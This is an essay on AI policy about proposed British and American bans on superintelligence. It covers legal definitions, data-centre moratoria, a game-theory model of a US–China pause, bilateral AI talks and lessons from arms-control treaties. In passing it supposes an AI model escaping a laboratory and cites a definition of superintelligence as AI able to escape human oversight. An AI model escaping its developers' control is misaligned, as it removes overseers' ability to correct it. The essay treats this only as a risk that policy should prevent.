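The British government declined to support Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. It said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

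Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued that the country has in effect already banned superintelligence. He said it lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, calls this an overstatement. A developer that trains on other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit but is probably not committing a crime. It can also train abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the AI company Stability AI over its training data but dropped that part of its case because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

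The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. MPs had probably not debated it by the 19th, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described that day's debate as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Ten Minute Rule bills usually come late on Fridays and run out of time. Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law.

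The American bill, S. 5493, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterms should help them get a hearing. But President Trump, who said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Even some groups worried about superintelligence have withheld their support. For example, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake".

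In November, Casar turned to a narrower proposal, calling for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was already planning a similar bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. A narrower bill might be easier to pass, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. Schlangen notes that the Sanders–Casar bill mentions the term only once and never defines it.

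### How can a law define a system that doesn't exist yet?

Lawmakers can use an AI system's capabilities, the compute that goes into it or the aim of the research to define what they want to stop.

| Basis | Example | Evidence for a court | Usable before the system exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system that beats people at most tasks | Test results and expert witnesses | Hardly |
| Compute | A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training plans, chip counts and job records | Yes |
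| Research aim | Work meant to let AI do AI research by itself | Plans, messages, budgets and code | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the aim |

A capability definition describes the danger most directly, but a court could hardly apply it to a system that nobody has trained. Testing the system after training would be too late. Both bills ban precursors to avoid this problem, but the list of precursors then starts to cover useful software. Small differences in wording also matter. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal by Sobel that defined superintelligence as AI able to compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability", so a prosecutor would have had to prove all three.

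Compute is much easier to prove. A court can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, and a regulator can do the same calculation from a training plan before the run starts. But the result doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, and better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on testing advanced AI sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but, to allow for such changes, lets the Energy Secretary propose another definition, which Congress would have to approve, according to Congress Docket. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and Congress takes two years to approve a proposal, developers could by then stay within the old limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the secretary made the proposal.

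Courts often judge people's aims, for instance when they try a conspiracy before anyone has carried it out. A company that told its staff to build an AI able to replace them as researchers would leave plenty of evidence of that aim. It is harder to decide how much automation is too much, because laboratories already use AI to write code and run experiments. The British draft's answer is human approval at each important stage, though companies could abuse it.

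MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, assumes that anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That may work between governments, but a criminal court would be unlikely to accept an assumption about a defendant's intentions that the defendant could not challenge. A national law could avoid the problem by making it an offence to exceed the compute limit, whatever the motive. It could apply a test of aims to research that needs little compute, and use capability tests only to decide when officials may shut down a finished model.

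American drafters have another reason to be precise. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) goes slightly too far when it concludes that Congress must now get technical definitions right in the statute itself. But if Congress gave no agency that power, judges would decide what "could lead to" superintelligence means, and they might strike the phrase down as too vague for a criminal law. The British draft depends much more on ministers, who could add precursor skills and forbidden kinds of research by regulation.

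### Could governments stop the data centres instead?

A ban on building data centres avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, since officials can see a construction site. Sanders tried this first, proposing a moratorium in March in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026). He said he was targeting data centres to slow the advance of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026).

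A moratorium would slow frontier AI without stopping it, because companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. If it held the largest training runs at their present size, effective compute would grow about threefold a year through better algorithms alone, instead of 15-fold, and one ordinary year's gains would take about two and a half years. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, at least at first, because companies could devote more of their existing chips to a single run, install newer chips where the law allowed it, or build abroad.

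The moratorium would also be badly targeted. Hospitals and small businesses that use AI services would compete with the laboratories for the same limited computing power, and a laboratory preparing a dangerous training run might be able to outbid them.

Local voters have gone further than Congress. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

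These votes are weak evidence of support for stopping AI. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a developer that brought its own power supply and used less water might win some of them over. A town can block a data centre on its own land but not in the next county. If enough places refused, building would become slower and more expensive, and the supply of new compute would grow less quickly. But the effect on AI would be accidental. A town might reject a data centre meant for hospital records while an existing one in another state trained the next frontier model.

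### How much time would a lone stop gain?

Anthropic has provided a small test of one developer slowing down alone. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Nobody has observed this effect, but a small one is plausible because Anthropic's competitors did not stop and Anthropic itself continued with smaller-scale research.

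A national law would do more, because it would stop all of a country's laboratories at once. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause in the United States alone would gain about six months. The main limit is how soon foreign laboratories could catch up. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American ones.

The gain also depends on how fast foreign laboratories would advance without American ones. Suppose Chinese laboratories are three months behind when the United States stops. If they then advance as fast as the American ones would have, the world will reach each later milestone three months late, however long the American stop lasts. If they advance at half that pace, a milestone that American laboratories would have reached in a year will take them 30 months, a delay of a year and a half.

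There is reason to expect an American stop to slow AI development abroad somewhat. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and rely heavily on American-designed chips, and Ron Bodkin credits American spending with much of their progress. According to its summary, the Sanders–Casar proposal would also make it US policy to use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. But a long American stop would encourage other governments to build up their own laboratories, and American researchers and investors could move to them. Even an 18-month delay would be far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for.

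A British stop would gain much less time. Britain's most important frontier laboratory is Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. Under the May draft, activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom would not by themselves be an offence. But the law would treat an activity as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the United Kingdom, so a team in London could not escape it just by using a data centre in Iowa. Google could escape it by moving the team to California, and the stop would then have delayed one company's work by a few months.

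### Is a national law a first step towards a treaty?

Supporters of these bills also want other countries to act, and don't claim that one country can keep the world safe by itself. Sobel argues that his bill would make the government face the threat, and he wants Britain to make AI safety and regulation part of its G20 presidency in 2027. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham asked for "a coalition of the willing". The May draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-convene an international meeting of ministers every six months. The American bill would similarly require the new department and the State Department to pursue agreements. ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on bans of their own.

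Even without the bill, Burnham has called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker cooperation on AI and has promised a new global code. A government that asks others to ban superintelligence is more convincing if it has banned it at home. But Britain would give up little by doing so, and its ban would not make the United States or China much more secure.

An American law would matter far more, because the United States would be giving up its lead. It would also create inspectors, reporting rules and a legal definition that a treaty could use. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it isn't a reply to the objection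 that a foreign company would carry on.

Congress could answer part of that objection by passing a ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching one that inspectors could check. American companies would lose nothing if China refused, and China would know in advance what the United States had agreed to do. But nobody would have to stop in the meantime. Both bills would instead take effect whatever other countries did, the American pause as soon as the law passed and the British draft three months after royal assent.

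## Would the United States and China agree to stop?

Before signing a treaty to stop AI, each government would ask whether it could gain by breaking the treaty and whether its rival might break it first. An example with invented numbers shows how the answers depend on how much each government fears a catastrophe and how much it trusts the other.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two equally strong countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence or stop. The winner of a race gains 10 points and the other country loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so these gains and losses average out to 0. Whether one country races or both do, there is also the same chance, p, that the new system escapes control and both countries lose 100 points. If both stop, each scores 0.

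| Choices | Country A's average score | If p is 5% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B stops | 10(1−p) − 100p | 4.5 | −12 |
| A stops, B races | −10(1−p) − 100p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −100p | −5 | −20 |

If B has stopped, A gains by racing only if 10(1−p) is greater than 100p, so p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If p is higher, the gain isn't worth the risk even to a country with no competitor, so neither country has a reason to leave a mutual stop.

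If B is racing, A should race too, however high the risk. If A stops, B will still create the same danger, and A will also lose the race. With a 20% risk, A scores −20 by racing and −28 by stopping.

Above 9%, then, the situation is stable if both countries stop and also if both race. Each would much prefer that both stopped, but neither can bring that about alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. Below 9%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would still do better if both stopped, but each would do even better by cheating while the other stopped.

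### How much trust would a stop need?

A country rarely knows for certain what its rival will do. Racing improves A's expected position in the contest by 10(1−p) points whatever B does, but it adds to the danger only if B has stopped. So stopping is better for A only if it thinks the probability that B will stop is greater than (1−p)/(10p). If the risk p is 10%, A must be more than 90% sure that B will stop. That threshold falls to 40% if the risk is 20%, and to 10% if the risk is 50%.

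Both governments have to be worried about AI for an agreement to stop to work. If American leaders put the risk at 20% but Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China would gain by cheating. The Americans would know this and have little reason to trust a Chinese promise, however frightened they were themselves.

Inspections can partly make up for a lack of fear about the danger, because they might catch a cheat early enough for the other country to rejoin the race on equal terms. With a 5% risk, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 47%. With a 1% risk, that chance has to be about 90%. Two governments that doubt the danger could still keep an agreement, but only with very good inspectors.

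These thresholds depend on the invented scores. If winning scored 50 points and losing scored −50, a stop would be stable only above a 33% risk. If a catastrophe scored −1,000 instead of −100, a 1% risk would be enough to make a stop stable. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic has put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. An official who accepted that figure could still favour either policy, depending on how much they valued victory.

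### What the example leaves out

The United States and China are not equally strong. If American laboratories had an 80% chance of winning, and racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, a race would be worth 0.7 points to the United States and −10.7 to China. China would therefore want a mutual stop and the United States would not. It takes a higher perceived risk to make the leading country agree to stop than the one behind.

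The risk may also depend on how many countries are racing, because a country with no close rival could spend more time on testing. If the risk were 10% with one country racing and above 19% with two, the second country would do better to let its rival win. Few governments would find that easy to accept, but it weakens the argument that a country must always race if its rival does.

Real governments can also slow down without stopping, and they don't control everything their companies and armed forces do. A mutual stop isn't worth 0 either, since both countries would give up some of the benefits of AI. Even so, the example shows that diplomacy would have to change each side's estimate of the danger, its confidence in the other, and the chance of catching a violation in time.

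### What have the two governments agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they began a new dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue it. The Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, and the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the talks are only about systems that surpass humans.

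*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments. Officials will "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what it would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

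A Chinese commentary published in early October, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives a fuller idea of what the next session might cover. A person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told its author that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests three:

- Officials could agree on categories of risk, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.
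- They could decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so.
- They could bring more countries into the discussion.

The first two would be useful groundwork for a treaty. Governments with a common definition of loss of control could compare their estimates of the danger, and a record of real incidents would give them evidence for those estimates. But the agenda includes no limit on training or chips.

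It is unclear whether the November session took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as planned for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the session.

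Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that it applies only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Such requirements would still be ordinary regulation.

### The understanding on military AI

The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

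The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the military understanding. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Compliance would be hard to check, because even an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, not how powerful an AI system companies may build.

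None of these agreements limits AI development. The dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither country has offered to count its chips, admit inspectors or give notice of a large training run. MIRI proposes a six-stage route to a treaty, and the two countries have not yet completed the first stage, which includes tracking chips.

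The two countries are still competing over hardware. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips again. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the move would limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm public gestures alongside unresolved disputes over chips and export controls.

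### Would China want a slowdown?

Chinese officials apparently have not replied directly to the American calls for a slowdown. On 28 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer concerned who should take part in governing AI, and it fits poorly with MIRI's proposal for a council in which the United States and China could each block any decision.

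In Washington, Xi said that people must ensure AI stays under human control. In Shenzhen, he urged the members of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, to use more AI in their industries, and called AI one of the engines of growth. His remarks are compatible with strict safety rules, but they give no sign that China would stop building stronger systems.

China's weaker position gives it a reason to accept a mutual stop, because it has less chance of winning a race. But Chinese leaders could see an American proposal as an attempt to keep China permanently in second place, especially while the United States keeps tightening its export controls. They also seem to be preparing for a long competition. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington lets them buy, because China is trying to develop its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind.

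Some American sceptics fear that a pause would help China catch up. If a treaty stopped frontier training but let factories and chip research continue, China could use the time to close the hardware gap and then withdraw. This is a good objection to a treaty that covers only training, but it is much weaker against MIRI's draft or Krueger's plan, which also deal with chip production. Supporters of talks reply that China has more reason to sign while it is behind than it will have in two years. If they are right, the United States could get better terms now than later, though its lead also makes it less willing to seek a treaty.

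### Trump's shifting position

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later he agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with Xi, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

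He combined both attitudes in a speech to APEC leaders on 19 November. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He also said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. In the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he instead opposes "globalist" regulation. Either wording would cover a treaty to stop AI, but "globalist" would refer to international rules in particular, while "robust" would also include strong domestic rules.

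Trump has therefore become more willing to admit that AI carries risks, though he has not accepted any limit on its capabilities. He might accept one if he thought it would preserve the American lead, but China would have little reason to sign a treaty that openly did that.

The talks also depend heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". MIRI's researchers want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. A formal treaty would bind later presidents more firmly, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can sign a less formal agreement without that vote, but the next president can abandon it just as easily.

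### The companies that asked to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted governments to be able to control the pace, which is a narrower request than a stop, and people who disagree about when to slow down could all support it.

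In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, supported the call. According to ABC News, Altman also scaled back OpenAI's own development and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Amodei warned in his announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

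That warning explains much of the companies' behaviour. An executive who fears a catastrophe but expects competitors to continue is in the same position as a country whose rival is racing. A binding rule would let the executive slow down without falling behind, so it is not surprising that people who run AI companies ask governments to restrain them. But the restraints they support are much weaker than a halt, which Amodei rejects.

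Chip makers have more to lose than AI companies. Under MIRI's draft, an AI company could keep selling access to its existing models, while a company like Nvidia could lose most of its market for new AI chips. Investors in data centres would suffer too, since they have paid for buildings and equipment expecting demand for computing to keep growing. The industry has already resisted much milder measures, such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act. ITIF's opposition to a ban and David Sacks's attack on Amodei's plan suggest that a president who wanted a stop would also face resistance from think tanks and advisers.

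### What does the public want?

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. This is only weak evidence that they would support a treaty with China. A person can want both proof of safety and for the United States to stay ahead, and may not have thought about which matters more. Support might fall if pollsters mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres or the loss of new AI services, and might rise if they said that China would have to follow the same rules.

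Legislators also care about how strongly voters feel. If most voters dislike superintelligence but vote based on prices and jobs, they will not force a president to negotiate.

### Could alarm make a stop look moderate?

David Krueger thinks opinion could change very quickly. In his view, once the public is concerned enough for governments to do anything substantial, it would take only a little more concern for removing advanced AI chips to look moderate. He thinks people who call such a plan extreme often reason as if the danger weren't real, even when they say they believe in it. Someone who really believed there was a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, he argues, would not find giving up some chips extreme.

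Krueger gives several reasons why frightened people would choose a stop over careful regulation:

- They would worry about more than extinction. A promise that AI companies will stay in control of their systems is not much comfort to people who expect those systems to take their jobs.
- They would understand a stop easily. Other plans depend on technical details that most people can't check, and a mistake in the details could let a dangerous system through.
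- They would distrust plans that give governments or other bodies power over a very powerful technology, or that rely on mass surveillance.
- They might not want machines to make people obsolete, even safely.

This account of how voters might react after a frightening accident is plausible, but it is less convincing about what governments would do next. Voters who distrust powerful institutions might also dislike the inspectors and international council that a treaty needs. If politicians persuaded them that a Chinese victory was the greater danger, they might demand that their government win the race. An accident that looked fixable might lead only to stricter testing.

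Sceptics doubt that public alarm would matter much. Some compare stopping AI to stopping the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and argue that governments and companies ignore public disapproval when the military and commercial rewards are large enough. Others think American leaders see AI as their best hope of reversing national decline, and would rather take its risks than accept that decline.

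One reply is that the Manhattan Project was secret, so the public could not object to it, whereas politicians today can hear from voters, scientists and company employees. Some campaigners add that most politicians don't want to risk extinction either, so public disapproval doesn't have to force a government to act against its wishes. In their view, many politicians are afraid to speak first, which makes this another stag hunt, inside each country, but they could act together if enough of them learned that colleagues and voters shared their concern. Such a change is easier to imagine in Washington than in Beijing, where voters can't remove the leadership and officials have less freedom to disagree in public.

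The two countries could also sign an agreement and continue the race in secret. Military agencies in both would be tempted to keep secret programmes, so negotiators might deliberately accept weak inspections. Each government would then suspect the other of running such programmes. Even a treaty like this might slow development, because companies would lose their customers and could no longer exchange ideas openly. But it could be worse than no treaty, because most safety researchers would be studying old public models while the most dangerous work went on in secret.

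### How likely is an agreement?

Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though they saw room for modest steps. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

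A treaty to stop frontier AI in the next year or two looks unlikely. The American president opposes strong regulation, China has not offered to restrain its own laboratories, and the inspections that could replace trust are not even on the announced agenda. Smaller agreements are more plausible. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle which incidents their governments must report. They could later promise to warn each other before very large training runs, which would require little of either side and give both some practice in checking the other's claims.

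A serious accident could speed up an agreement by raising both governments' estimates of the danger at once. But if a model escaped from an American laboratory and the US government kept the details secret, Chinese leaders would have no more reason to stop than before. They might also mistake the model's effects on their own networks for an American attack.

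## What do earlier bans and treaties show?

Governments have given up weapons and profitable products, but they have also signed bans and secretly broken them. In wartime, simple bans have restrained armies better than complicated rules have, though some very complicated agreements lasted for decades in peacetime.

| Case | Dates | What it restricts | How others check | Known cheating | How frontier AI differs |
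|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | International inspections | Syria, and Russia's use of nerve agents | Far greater military and commercial value |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran | Used throughout the economy |
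| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | 1972 to 2026 | Numbers and types of missiles and warheads | Satellites, data exchanges, later inspections | Various disputes; Russia stopped inspections | Harder to count, and the two sides may not be equal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Making and holding biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union | Large computing sites are easier to see |
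| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and air measurements | Smugglers, and factories in eastern China | No obvious substitute, and no trace in the air |
| Human reproductive cloning | From 1997 | Cloned babies, under many national laws | No international checks | No confirmed case | Enormous demand |
| US nuclear power | From the 1970s | Building or running a reactor without a licence | Federal inspectors | Not a ban | Richer developers and faster progress |

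### Simple bans and complicated limits

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present. It concludes that governments are more willing to give up a weapon if it seems horrible and has little military value. It also concludes that an agreement is more likely to hold if the rule is clear, countries can obey it and check on each other, and few countries have to take part. Complete bans, such as those on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, have mostly lasted. Early twentieth-century rules that only limited how navies used submarines and where aircraft could drop bombs collapsed in wartime.

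The Chemical Weapons Convention is a complete ban. Its 193 members may not make, hold or use chemical weapons, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed that the last declared stocks had been destroyed. But enforcement has been weak. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using gas, and the other members did not suspend any of its rights until 2021. Some chemicals that can be used as weapons also have everyday uses, such as chlorine in water treatment, so the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and has long lists and detailed inspection rules for the chemical industry.

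The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Those members may still enrich uranium for power stations if they accept inspections. This makes cheating easier because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that Iran built secret nuclear facilities, which an exile group exposed in 2002. A ban on all enrichment would have been easier to police, but access to civilian nuclear technology helped persuade the other countries to sign. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

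The agreements between Washington and Moscow were the most complicated. They set separate limits for different kinds of weapon, and under the START I treaty inspectors from each country monitored certain sites in the other around the clock. Scharre and Lamberth think such complicated rules could work because only two countries had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, several of these treaties made East–West rivalry more stable and predictable. The treaties ended because the two governments no longer wanted them. The last, New START, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine.

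An AI treaty negotiated mainly by the United States and China would have the same two advantages, so complexity alone would not doom it.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is a simple ban, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Members promise never to make or hold biological weapons, but the convention provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

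The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued until the early 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The Soviet government kept tens of thousands of people quiet about its biological weapons program for well over a decade, so whistleblowers may not expose a secret AI project, which might need only a few hundred people. But an AI project could be harder to disguise, because it would need thousands of chips and a large power supply, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

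Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected the proposal, partly because it feared inspectors would learn companies' secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 article on biosecurity law, predicts that countries would struggle to agree on new obligations today.

Inspections are rare in arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major international agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have since abandoned. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), is that inspectors must see enough to reassure a rival, but not so much that they expose the inspected country's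 weaknesses.

### Could inspectors tell forbidden AI from permitted AI?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that two features largely determine how hard inspection is. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, because inspectors of a common technology see many things unrelated to the treaty.

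Long-range missiles show how much the first feature matters. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like space launch sites. The Americans dropped the demand, and the two countries agreed on limits.

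Prospects for an agreement are worst when a technology is widespread and looks the same in military and civilian use. Inspectors then need close access, but governments have the most to lose by granting it. Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology are in this group. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement covering any of these technologies, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

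In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve businesses, scientists and spies.

How hard an AI treaty would be to verify also depends on what it permits. Under licensing, inspectors would have to tell approved training runs from forbidden ones on machines that hold commercial and military secrets. If governments had removed all advanced AI chips, any large cluster would be proof of a violation. This gives David Krueger's plan better historical support than a list of successful bans does, but it doesn't apply to milder stops that leave the chips in place.

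Daley also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival then becomes less sure that the country is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal because those were the hardest to check. The nuclear powers later carried out more than a thousand underground tests. Negotiators on AI might similarly ban large training runs but exempt small experiments and research.

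### Why companies gave up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol ended most production of a profitable group of chemicals through gradual and fairly complicated rules. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, but the chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. At first the protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Members later agreed to phase CFCs out completely, with extra time and money for poorer countries and exemptions for products such as asthma inhalers. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, reports that the protocol has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

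Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell replacement chemicals, and people could still buy refrigerators. Some of these substitutes did not exist when negotiations began, and companies developed them partly because they expected regulation. Specialised AI might replace general-purpose systems in fields such as medicine, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power has no obvious substitute for it.

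CFCs are also unusually hard to hide because, unlike a secret AI training run, they leave a trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

### Restraint without a treaty

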